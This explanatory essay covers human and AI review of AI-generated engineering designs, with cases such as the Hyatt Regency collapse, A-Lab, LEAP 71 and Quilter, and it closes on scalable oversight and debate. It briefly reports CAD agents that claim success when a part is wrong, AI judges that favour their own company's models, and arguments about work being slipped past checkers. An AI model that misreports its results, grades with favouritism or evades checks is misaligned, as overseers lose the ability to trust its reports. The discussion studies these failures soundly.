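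*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and Fei, 2023) presented A-Lab's results in *Nature*. According to Chemistry World (2024), the laboratory performed 21 experiments a day for 17 days, and its team reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials. One objection was that A-Lab's predictions included only ordered crystals, which are much easier to calculate. Two metals in a crystal can alternate in a regular pattern (ordered) or occupy the same positions at random (disordered). Palgrave says two-thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

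The other objection was to the software's analysis of the X-ray data. In Rietveld refinement, the analyst adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one. Palgrave described the software's work as "completely novice human level" and said it had misidentified some products.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with more data, which Ceder said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

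*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, and analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand. It confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive.

In the correction, the original team largely concedes the point about novelty but defends most of its identifications. The re-analysis is the team's own, but reviewers assessed it, so it is stronger evidence than Ceder's first reply. A-Lab made 36 of its original 58 targets, or 62%, counting only the confirmed compounds. X-ray diffraction alone couldn't settle whether it had made four others, so those samples would have to be measured in a different way.

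## What do human reviewers add, and when do they fail?

The chemists who disputed A-Lab's results worked outside the project and saw its data only after publication. Engineering organisations try to get this kind of scrutiny before they build anything. At set points in a project, people who didn't make the design examine it, and someone then decides whether the work may continue.

### What a team must show

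NASA (2023) sets unusually detailed criteria for its own projects. At the preliminary design review, which comes before detailed design, the team must show that its requirements are final and trace back to the mission's goals, and that the preliminary design should meet them at an acceptable risk. The team also supplies a plan for verification and validation, and a list of places where a single failure could bring down the system.

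A critical design review comes before full-scale fabrication. By this review, the team needs a detailed design that meets the requirements with some margin, documents that define how the parts connect, and complete test plans.

At the preliminary review of a bracket that holds a pump, someone might ask whether the pump's weight is the only load, and discover that the team left out vibration. If no one asked until the critical review, the team would have to redo much of the detailed design.

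Reviews of chips and chemical plants also come just before a step that is hard to undo.

| Review | What follows if the design passes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | Detailed design | Final requirements, preliminary design, risks, plan for verification and validation |
| Critical design review | Fabrication, assembly and testing | Detailed design with margins, definitions of connections, test plans |
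| Chip sign-off | Tape-out | Layout, timing and power reports for the exact final version; test coverage; lists of waivers and known bugs |
| Pre-startup safety review | Hazardous chemicals enter the plant | A plant that matches its design, written procedures, trained staff, completed actions from the hazard study |

### Who can stop the project

NASA's standing review boards typically have 12 to 16 people from outside the project. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), the boards only give advice. A senior official decides whether the project enters its next phase. Under the procedure in *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (1995), the project manager must still answer the board's findings in writing, and the authority that called the review must approve the answers.

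Managers at a chip company usually make the final decision, although the factory can refuse the layout. US safety rules require the operator of a plant with highly hazardous chemicals to complete a pre-startup review, but the operator's own staff may do it.

Reviewers' independence matters because designers have deadlines and can easily read what they meant into a drawing that shows something else. Since 2015, the NASA directorates that run projects have also overseen the boards that review them, and the Inspector General warns that the directorates may "grade their own homework". In the Inspector General's survey, 5 of 23 board chairs and 12 of 109 members said they had felt pressure to change their scores or recommendations.

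More respondents reported practical problems. Of 125 people, 59 said that missing or late information had harmed a review, and 31 of 112 said their regular duties left too little time for review work. Even an independent expert can't check a document that arrives after the meeting, but the survey doesn't show how many design faults the boards missed because of these problems.

### What people can notice

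Human reviewers can question requirements that an automatic check takes as given. Someone who has installed heaters may know that the alarm sends 0 in an emergency, and someone who maintains parks may point out that people jump on benches. The physicists who objected to the tokamak controller's use of certain coils were enforcing a rule that nobody had written down.

People can also notice that two teams have made different assumptions, but only if they look at both sides of a connection. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes simple processors that an AI agent designed module by module, with an engineer approving its fixes at each stage. The modules passed their own tests, but approving them one at a time did not reveal that some used different data widths and others encoded the processor's instructions differently. These mismatches appeared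 when the agent joined the modules.

Other review work is tedious. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor's reset pin on a circuit board. A rule check can confirm that the pin is connected to something, but not to the circuit the manufacturer recommends. A reviewer has to look up that circuit in a datasheet, which may exceed 100 pages, and a moderately complex board can have hundreds of components.

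### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The fourth-floor walkway had hung directly above the second-floor one. Several people had reviewed the design but missed its most serious error, which they could have found with very little mathematics.

In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. A nut on the rod held up each walkway. The steel fabricator had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

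Suppose each walkway puts a load *P* on each rod. In the original design, the nut under the fourth-floor walkway supports only that walkway, so it carries *P*. The load from the second-floor walkway goes up the rod without passing through this nut. With the shorter rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor walkway, and the same nut must carry 2*P*. The roof carries 2*P* in both designs, so someone who checked only the total load would see no difference.

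The connection was too weak even before the change. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) calculated that the original arrangement would have had about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. The change doubled the load on the connection, which reduced this to about 30%. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) gives the connection's tested strength as 18,600 pounds, while the code required 40,700. Marshall and colleagues estimate that 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell, and conclude that the original arrangement would have held them.

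*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the court opinion on the engineers' licences, explains how the connection passed review. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, intended the fabricator to design it, but the fabricator understood from the drawings that Duncan's firm already had. When the fabricator proposed the shorter rods, Duncan accepted them without making the necessary calculations. According to Bernhardt, the engineers asked for a formal change request, but the fabricator never sent one.

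An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was. A technician at Duncan's firm then checked the fabricator's drawings and asked about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan answered that the two-rod arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings.

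Duncan's firm had another chance to catch the error during construction, when the lobby's roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the firm to recheck the whole lobby, and the firm's president, Jack Gillum, promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

The three stamps made it look as if three checks had been done, but no one had calculated the load on the connection. People asked the right questions, but each time the engineer whose work was in doubt answered them. If the technician could have asked an engineer outside the project, that person would probably have found the doubled load within minutes. Bernhardt recommends an independent review inside the firm, and a formal process even for changes that seem insignificant.

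### How well do people review an AI's work?

There is little direct evidence on how often engineers catch faults in AI-made physical designs. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tests AI agents that make CAD models and sometimes report success when the part is wrong. It leaves the question of whether engineers would notice these errors to a follow-up study.

Evidence from other work suggests that people rely too much on automated advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. When people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

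The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In many design reviews, rejecting a drawing also takes more work than approving it, because a reviewer can approve with a click but must explain a rejection in writing. A company could reduce this difference by requiring a short written reason for approval as well.

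Most of these participants were probably not experienced engineers, who may be more suspicious. In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who work on chip design about their use of AI and found that one of the largest difficulties was controlling the context of an exchange with the AI. This also affects reviewers, because a reviewer who doesn't know which documents the AI used can't easily tell what it overlooked.

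### Ten times as many designs

Suppose a company's reviewers have 120 hours a week and receive 10 designs, so each design gets 12 hours. Two of the 10 are faulty, and a 12-hour review has a 60% chance of finding the fault. On average, 0.8 faulty designs pass review each week.

An AI now delivers 100 designs a week, of which 20 are faulty. If the reviewers keep spending 12 hours on each design, they finish 10 a week and the queue grows by 90. After four weeks, the queue holds 36 weeks of work.

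If reviewers look at every design, each one gets 1.2 hours. Assuming that every hour of review has the same chance of finding a fault that earlier hours missed, the chance of finding it in that time is 1 − 0.4^0.1, or about 9%. Roughly 18 faulty designs then get through each week, about 23 times as many as before, although the AI's designs are no worse than the old ones.

An automatic filter would help, but it wouldn't give reviewers much more time per design. If it rejected 90% of faulty designs and 10% of sound ones, 74 of the 100 would remain, and each would get 1.6 hours of review. About 1.8 faulty designs would get through, and nearly all of the improvement would come from the filter.

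The company has better options if the 100 designs are alternatives for a few products. It can use automatic scores to choose a few designs and review those fully. It can also move some of the reviewers' time to the specifications. If the 100 designs came from 10 specifications, spending six hours on each specification would take half of the week. Correcting one wrong requirement could then fix ten designs.

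### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can at least read everything. DRCY, the system that Dumont and colleagues describe, finds the datasheets for a circuit board's components and checks the board's schematic against them, pin by pin. It takes less than 20 minutes for a typical ten-page schematic, and several large companies use it. Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which supplies DRCY, and they don't report how many errors it finds or how many of its warnings are false.

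*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of error for chip code. Twelve AI reviewers each saw a specification and one short module of RTL code and judged, without running the code, whether it was correct. The test included 114 faulty modules and a correct version of each. Five of the reviewers show the range of results.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
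|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Most of the AI reviewers rarely missed a bug but rejected a lot of good code. If GPT-5.4 reviewed the company's 100 designs at these rates, it would reject about 19 of the 20 faulty ones and 23 of the 80 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 would also reject about 19 faulty designs, but only one or two sound ones. Mahmud tested none of today's strongest models, which may do better. But the modules had at most 134 lines, and such a test would not reveal the mismatches between modules that Mohammed found.

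Reviewers can correctly reject a design but give the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they identified a legal piece of code as the fault and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have changed the wrong line. Across all reviewers, 94% of correct rejections identified the real fault.

Asking GPT-4.1 to work through the code before giving its verdict also raised its accuracy, from 70% to 86%. When models gave the verdict first, their reasoning sometimes contradicted it, but they didn't correct the wrong verdict.

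Asking the same model several times helped much less. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, and each model's five answers all agreed on 93–94% of the modules. A majority vote was no more accurate than a single answer. This is a concern for DRCY, which runs several copies of a reviewer and gives more weight to a finding that several copies report, because repetition won't correct a misreading that every copy shares. DRCY's use of datasheets is probably a better safeguard, because they come from outside the model.

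We can't tell from Mahmud's test whether AI reviewers share the errors of the AI that made the design, because most of the faulty code came from Qwen models and none of the reviewers was a Qwen model. Another part of the study gives a hint of favouritism. Two AI judges graded the reviewers' explanations without knowing who had written them, and both graded models from their own company more generously, by up to 9 percentage points in one case.

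Having another company's model review a design may add little when the generator is already very good, though it seems a sensible precaution. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) compared 17 models on 156 coding problems. Most of the problems that one model never solved were solved by another, but the best model solved 148 by itself and all 17 together solved only 150. However, these results are for writing code rather than reviewing it, and a model may recognise an error in code that it couldn't have written correctly.

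AI reviewers can do more if they have tools. In *HWRE-BENCH*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol a specification and a finished circuit with eight planted defects. To pass, it had to write a test that accepted the correct circuit and rejected a version with any one of the defects, and supply an input that exposed each defect. It passed in three of five valid runs when it received a list of the circuit's gates and wires, and in two of four when it received only the layout. A test that exposes a defect is much more useful to an engineer than an opinion, because anyone can rerun it. Unlike a reviewer of a real chip, though, GPT-6.1 Sol knew how many defects there were to find.

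### When a tool's output needs an independent check

Safety standards already have rules for how far to trust design software. DO-254, the standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, distinguishes design tools, which can put an error into the hardware, from verification tools, which can only fail to find one. If something independent will check a tool's output, the team doesn't have to prove that the tool itself is reliable.

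Without an independent check, what the team must do depends on how dangerous a hardware failure would be. For the more critical hardware, the team must either show that the tool has a relevant record of use or qualify it, which means collecting evidence that it works correctly for this purpose. This requirement applies at a lower level of danger for design tools than for verification tools.

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, uses a different method to reach a similar result. The team asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If it could, the team rates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error.

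| Confidence that the process will prevent or catch the tool's error | Tool confidence level | Must the team qualify the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | No |
| Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Low | TCL3 | Yes, usually with stronger evidence for the most critical functions |

Suppose an AI agent writes the RTL code for a chip that controls a car's brakes. If a separate team writes the tests and a formal tool proves the main safety properties, the company can argue for TCL1. If the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistakes as the code, so TCL3 is more realistic.

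Qualifying the agent would be difficult because the evidence applies only to a particular version used in a particular way. AI companies often replace their models, and the same request can produce different code on different days. Both standards therefore give companies a good reason to check the AI's output independently. The check has to be real, though: the Hyatt's drawings had three stamps, and counting those as independent checks would have been a serious mistake.

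### Before an engineer seals a design

In the United States, a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the final plans for many buildings and public works. Plans for chips and most manufactured products don't need a seal. Missouri's statute, as quoted in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, covers documents that the engineer prepared or that others prepared under the engineer's "personal supervision", and the engineer is personally responsible for their contents.

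The statute doesn't mention AI, but the Hyatt case shows how a court may treat an engineer who seals work without checking it. Gillum sealed a drawing of the walkway connections without reviewing it or making sure someone else had. Smith's opinion upheld the finding of gross negligence and the loss of both engineers' licences. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* says an engineer can't delegate the duty that Duncan neglected. A court is unlikely to excuse an engineer for delegating it to an AI.

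An engineer who seals an AI-assisted design should therefore know where its requirements and loads came from, and should use a method that doesn't rely on the AI to recalculate the parts whose failure would be most serious. Any later change to those parts should be checked the same way. The engineer should also keep the calculations. Duncan testified that he had made one of the calculations needed for the shorter rods, but the firm's records didn't contain it.

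## When is it better to build a prototype than to keep checking?

An engineer about to approve a design can usually think of one more thing to recalculate. But every extra simulation or review takes time and money, and sometimes spending them on a prototype would reveal more.

### What another check is worth

A further check is worth its price if that price is less than

chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided by finding it early

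Suppose a chip has a 30% chance of containing a fault that would force a respin. A proposed simulation would have a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Finding it before tape-out would save $20 million. The simulation is therefore worth up to 0.3 × 0.5 × $20 million = $3 million.

Teams rarely know these probabilities well, but a rough estimate may be enough. If the simulation costs $1 million, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a fault multiplied by the chance of finding it is more than 5%. For example, a 15% chance of a fault and a 40% chance of finding it multiply to 6%.

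The cost of a check includes the delay and false alarms it causes. If the simulation delays tape-out by three weeks, at $500,000 a week, the delay costs $1.5 million. If the design has a 70% chance of being sound, the simulation has a 20% chance of flagging a sound design, and each false alarm costs $1 million in engineering work to dismiss, false alarms add an average of 0.7 × 0.2 × $1 million = $140,000. If the simulation would be worth $3 million before these costs, the company should pay no more than about $1.36 million to run it.

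A company that cares mostly about its launch date can do the same calculation with weeks as the unit. If a respin takes 13 weeks, the simulation saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 13, or about two weeks. It is worth running if it takes less time than that.

A second check is usually worth less than the first. Out of 100 such chips, 30 have the fault and the first simulation finds it in 15, so 15 of the 85 chips that pass, or about 18%, are still faulty. A second check that finds half of those faults is worth about $1.8 million, while one that relies on nearly the same assumptions as the first and finds only 5% of them is worth about $180,000. Both checks could find 50% of all faults when used alone, so a tool's overall detection rate doesn't show how much it would add after the first check.

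A prototype can reveal faults that no available check would find, such as a pump vibration that the specification didn't mention. Cheaper prototypes also make checking beforehand less valuable. If a failed build costs $50,000 instead of $20 million, the simulation is worth only $7,500, which probably won't pay for a month of an engineer's time.

### Making a failed build cheaper

Engineers can reduce the loss from a failed build. For chemical processes they use pilot plants, and the table lists methods for chips and mechanical parts.

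| Method | How it reduces the loss | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable chip (FPGA), as with Redwood | Engineers load a corrected circuit, often within hours | Doesn't test the final layout or its manufacture |
| Shared manufacturing run | Several teams split the cost of one set of masks | Each team gets few chips and must wait for a scheduled run |
| Spare logic gates | A repair changes some wiring masks instead of the whole set | The right gates must be close to the fault |
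| Off switches for new features | Firmware disables a faulty feature | The chip loses that feature |
| Test piece | Engineers break a small sample instead of the whole part | The sample may differ from the part |
| Scale model | A smaller object costs less to lose | Heat, flow and stress change with size |

If 20 designs of equal size share a $10 million set of masks, each team pays $500,000. A shared run also tests the real manufacturing process. Spare gates and off switches add little to the cost of a chip, but the team must add them before tape-out, when it can only guess where the errors will be.

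A test piece is useful only if it reproduces what happened to the real part. Fabbaloo's *NASA Investigates Catastrophic 3D Printed Rocket Engine Failure During Hot Fire Test* describes a combustion chamber that broke along a line where the printer had stopped and restarted. The metal there was about a thousand times as porous as in a well-made part. Test bars printed without a break would not have reproduced the fault. NASA's researchers printed bars with controlled interruptions and found that interruptions can be safe if properly managed.

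Scale models are common where the full-size object takes years to develop. The French space agency CNES plans to fire a reduced-size version of a powerful new engine in 2028, according to European Spaceflight's *CNES Sets 2028 Target for Hot-Fire Test of New High-Thrust Rocket Engine*. CNES will set a detailed schedule for the full-size engine only after that test, and expects the engine and its test stand to take more than a decade.

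### A processor tested on a real board

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) describe how AI agents turned a very simple processor into one that can start up to three instructions at once and run them out of order. A person set the goals, suggested the main directions and approved the work. The agents wrote and checked the code and could test it on an FPGA board.

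For three of the changes in the final processor, the records list 115 logic simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 board runs. An implementation fits the code to the FPGA's layout in software and doesn't need a board. The agents wrote 29 candidate versions, simulated 27, implemented 6 and ran 2 on the board. These counts don't cover the rest of the processor's development.

The simulations compared the result of every instruction with a reference model, and short runs gave a first estimate of speed. The implementations revealed timing problems, which a logic simulation doesn't show because it ignores physical delays. For example, one change made a signal arrive 0.291 nanoseconds too late for a 130 MHz clock, so the agents rearranged that part of the circuit.

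Tests on the board revealed a slowdown that short simulations had missed. An agent had changed how the processor guesses where a program will go next. Over 10 rounds of CoreMark, the speed test that Verkor also used for VerCore, the new version needed fewer clock cycles than the old one. Over 8,000 rounds on the board, it needed about 10% more than the old one. The agent rejected the change after two board runs, and a full-length simulation confirmed the cycle count more than three hours later.

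The new version had been 2.6% faster until round 238, when it suddenly slowed down and never recovered. The processor sometimes reads from memory before earlier writes have finished. If this causes an error, it repeats the read and records a prediction about how long to wait next time. One such prediction made a read wait so long that it could never go wrong again, so nothing triggered a correction to the prediction. Clearing that prediction removed the sudden slowdown.

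The simulator represented this fault correctly. Simulating the final processor for all 8,000 rounds took 3.9 hours, so simulating 300 rounds would have taken roughly nine minutes and shown the slowdown. But nobody knew in advance that 300 rounds were needed. Testing all 8,000 rounds on the FPGA took 24.5 minutes, including the implementation, so the agents didn't have to guess how many would be enough.

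The board let the agents reject a bad version hours earlier, but it gave only the total number of cycles, so they went back to simulation to find the cause. Itoh and Kadomoto also required a matching full-length simulation before they accepted the final design. The speed comparison used a single processor thread on one desktop computer, and the board's advantage would be smaller against a faster simulator.

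### Quilter's computer board

Building early made sense for Quilter's AI-designed board, which started up on the first try. The software uses machine learning but is not a language model. According to VentureBeat, it is trained by reinforcement learning, placing parts and routing tracks one step at a time and getting feedback on whether the result meets electrical, thermal and manufacturing limits.

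According to Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), only the board's layout was new. The team kept the published schematic of an existing computer from the chip maker NXP, and engineers fixed the positions of the connectors and decided which area of the board each group of parts would occupy. Quilter estimates that 10% of first versions work, but that figure is a poor comparison for this board because some of the other 90% presumably failed due to faulty schematics.

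The computer has two boards, one for the processor and memory and one for the connectors. Quilter's *Project Speedrun* reports that the software ran for 27 hours and completed 98% of the routing. Engineers then spent a total of 38.5 hours cleaning up the two boards, not counting preparation. Professionals had quoted 428 hours to lay out both boards by hand, but nobody measured how long that would have taken.

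Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes a fault in a raw layout that had passed its design rule check. Signals between a processor and its memory must arrive almost together, so designers adjust the lengths of the tracks to match their delays. Quilter's software didn't account for the extra delay in the vias. Engineers included it, found that several tracks missed their targets, and corrected them by hand. The boards that started up used the corrected layout, and Quilter doesn't report building the raw version.

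In *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), Quilter reports that several copies of the boards started Linux, ran the memory at full speed, and handled a camera, a display and network traffic at the same time. This is good evidence that the layout basically works. But the memory controller adjusts itself to compensate for small imperfections, so a successful start doesn't show how close the tracks are to failing. Quilter hadn't yet finished testing for heat, radio interference, signal margins, long-term reliability or differences across a larger batch. A problem with any of these could mean redoing the layout.

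Quilter made all of these measurements itself. The company has released the design files from before and after the cleanup, so other engineers can look for layout faults, and it scheduled a live repeat of the start-up test for the following March. "First try" refers only to fabrication. Quilter mentions "countless nightly compile runs" before that, and engineers' corrections became rules for later runs.

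It still made sense to build the boards at that point. The connector board took three days to fabricate and three to assemble. If a failed pair of boards cost $20,000, including the lost time, a check that found half of all faults would be worth only $9,000, even with a 90% chance of a fault. Radio interference is also much easier to measure on a real board than to predict.

### LEAP 71's rocket engines

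LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, uses software called Noyron to generate rocket engines from requirements such as thrust, propellant and chamber pressure. News reports often call Noyron AI. Co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that it consists of algorithms, physics and rules, and always gives the same output for the same input, but Fast Company Middle East reports that he said it uses machine learning.

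The system seems better described as coded engineering rules than as machine learning. In TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*, Kayser says an engineering AI can be built only by manually translating knowledge into it. Giving the same output every time doesn't rule out machine learning, since a trained neural network can do that too.

At the company's invitation, a TCT reporter watched the first engine test on 14 June 2024 at Airborne Engineering's site in England. The copper engine was designed for 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to hold up about 500 kg, and had cooling channels as narrow as 0.8 millimetres. Nobody had scanned the channels for leftover metal powder, so the engineers put the combustion chamber in an ultrasonic bath, and specks of metal came out.

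The team tried to leave the tests most likely to destroy the engine until last. It first blew nitrogen through the cold engine at a target of 0.67 kilograms per second. Only 0.583 got through, because the pressure dropped much more than Noyron had predicted. A second attempt reached 0.654, perhaps because the first had flushed out debris. The engineers also suspected that the channels were rougher than expected, and LEAP 71 later said it would change the shape of the channels in future engines. The team then fired the engine for 3.5 seconds with less oxygen than normal, and for 12 seconds with the normal mixture. An inspection afterwards found no damage.

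The reporter's flow figures are the nearest thing to an independent measurement of how well Noyron predicted the engine's behaviour. In *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), Airborne Engineering confirms the thrust and the long burn but gives no data. Most information about later engines comes from LEAP 71.

Two of those engines were aerospikes, in which the hot gas flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. The spike is hard to cool. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* covers the first aerospike, and 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* covers a later pair of engines that burned methane.

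| Engine | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kN, bell nozzle, June 2024 | Two burns without damage | Unexpected pressure loss in the first cold test |
| 5 kN, aerospike, December 2024 | Fired on the first attempt | Ran too hot, so LEAP 71 didn't risk another burn |
| 20 kN, bell nozzle, methane | Stable, with combustion efficiency above 93% | None reported |
| 20 kN, aerospike, methane | Reached its full chamber pressure | Only one burn because of start-up problems |

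Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that every engine worked. That is fair if "worked" means the engine lit and produced thrust, but a launch company needs an engine that starts reliably, and it may have to burn for minutes. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that LEAP 71 has fired dozens of engines, but nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate without a public list of all the tests and their results.

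LEAP 71 uses the tests partly to correct Noyron. The first engine stayed cooler than expected, for example, so the company updated its thermal models. One test of a real engine can improve every later design, so the formula for a single check underestimates its value.

Test stands are scarce, though. Engineers at the 2024 test told TCT that some engines took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test. Designing an engine faster doesn't shorten that queue. The wait makes a quick check just before the test more valuable. The ultrasonic bath took only minutes, while a blocked channel could waste a slot that the team had waited a year for.

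LEAP 71's next aerospike is ten times as powerful as the methane one. Aspire Space, which wants it for a reusable rocket, planned a full series of firings for later in 2026, and TCT Magazine reported they would begin in the third quarter. No results appear to be public yet. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (2025), engines of this general kind can fail in many ways, some catastrophic. A larger engine can do more damage when it fails, so checking it beforehand is worth more.

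### Where building first is unacceptable

A team can accept a failed rocket test if everybody is out of the way. At LEAP 71's first firing, most people watched by camera from a neighbouring test bay. *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes four hobby rockets that a language-model agent designed using ordinary simulation and CAD software. All four flew stably, but only two came back fit to fly again, and the measured altitudes were about 80% of those predicted. For small rockets at an organised launch, the results are useful and the losses minor, but the same losses would be intolerable with passengers on board.

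When a failure could kill someone, engineers shouldn't use the formula for the value of a check to decide whether to keep checking. If the chance of a fault is low enough, almost any check will look too expensive, and the people who save the money are usually not the people at risk. Engineers may still build prototypes in such cases, but they must not test the design's safety on patients, workers or the public.

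For an implant, a team can start with tests on a machine. A part that bends with every heartbeat will bend about 380 million times in ten years at 72 beats a minute. A machine that bends it 50 times a second can do the same in about three months. The machine doesn't reproduce everything that happens inside a body, though, so the team needs more than bench results before it treats the first patient.

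A pressure vessel full of gas can burst violently. Engineers calculate how thick its walls must be before anyone builds it. They then usually test the finished vessel by filling it with water and raising the pressure above the working level. Water barely compresses, so it stores far less energy than gas and a failure is much less dangerous. Passing the test shows that the vessel is strong enough when new, but not that it will survive years of corrosion.

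Engineers can't safely test a whole hotel to failure, but they can test parts of it. Loading a sample of the Hyatt Regency's walkway connection until it failed would have shown how weak the connection was.

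## What does this teach about supervising AI when checking is costly?

Loading a walkway connection until it breaks is much easier than designing a hotel. Much of the research on scalable oversight assumes that checking AI's work is, in general, also easier than producing it, so people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, makes this argument about code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding every bug in a large program, but they can much more easily tell whether a suspicious line is a bug once a language model points to it. Wei gives the example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Solving a puzzle takes many attempts, while checking a finished grid is trivial.

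### The dispute over whether checking is easier

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method described below, argues from everyday delegation that work can be easier to check than to do. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and a customer can tell that a program is useful without being able to write one. Christiano also says that confirming someone else has built a good graphics chip is much easier than building one, provided the person checking can run experiments on it. Christiano thinks judging a design and its manufacturing process is almost certainly easier than producing them too, but claims less first-hand experience there.

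On this view, checking doesn't have to be perfect. A reviewer who can't follow the work can send it back and ask for a clearer version. A critic who finds a security hole can usually prove it exists by breaking into the system.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists use the term NP, roughly, for problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as equations and passwords. These problems are easy to check by definition, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

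Christiano replied that someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't understand can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring when the program's author is trying to get something past the checker, because the checker then has to be ready for anything.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that close research into a randomly chosen possession, such as a keyboard or a fridge, would usually reveal faults worth paying to avoid that the buyer didn't know to look for. A comment on the essay describes a product that the company can't test repeatedly and that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. If it fails, the worker who made one connector may never learn whether that connector caused the failure.

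The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Christiano compares the effort of checking with the effort of designing, while Wentworth is concerned with how much a checker misses. Checking a chip could take a hundredth of the effort of designing it and still miss a fault that forces a respin. A company about to pay for a set of masks mostly needs to know how many faulty designs pass the check.

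### The dispute applied to physical design

Many questions about a design fit Christiano's view that checking work is easier than producing it. Software can measure the gap between two wires far more easily than it can route them, and an engineer could have found the doubled load at the Hyatt Regency within minutes.

Other questions have no reliable answer until someone builds the object. LEAP 71's team blew nitrogen through its engine's cooling channels and learned how much pressure they lost. In Christiano's graphics chip example, a customer can quickly find out whether a finished chip is fast by running programs on it, but the company has to decide before tape-out, when there is no chip to test.

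A checker also can't test a design against a requirement that nobody specified. The pump's vibration and the physicists' unwritten objection to certain tokamak coils are examples, and Wentworth's fridge is a good comparison.

In some cases, producing a design is easier than checking one. An engineer who designs an amplifier can stick to familiar shapes, but a reviewer has to check whatever is submitted, including the random-looking patterns of metal from the Princeton group. The reviewer could send such a pattern back and ask for a familiar one, but that would mean giving up the performance that made it attractive. Redoing the work doesn't help much either. When a question has one right answer, a checker can solve it independently and compare. But thousands of different brackets could hold the same pump, so an engineer who designs another one learns little about whether the AI's bracket will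 crack.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest between two AI systems. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the debaters chose which ones it saw.

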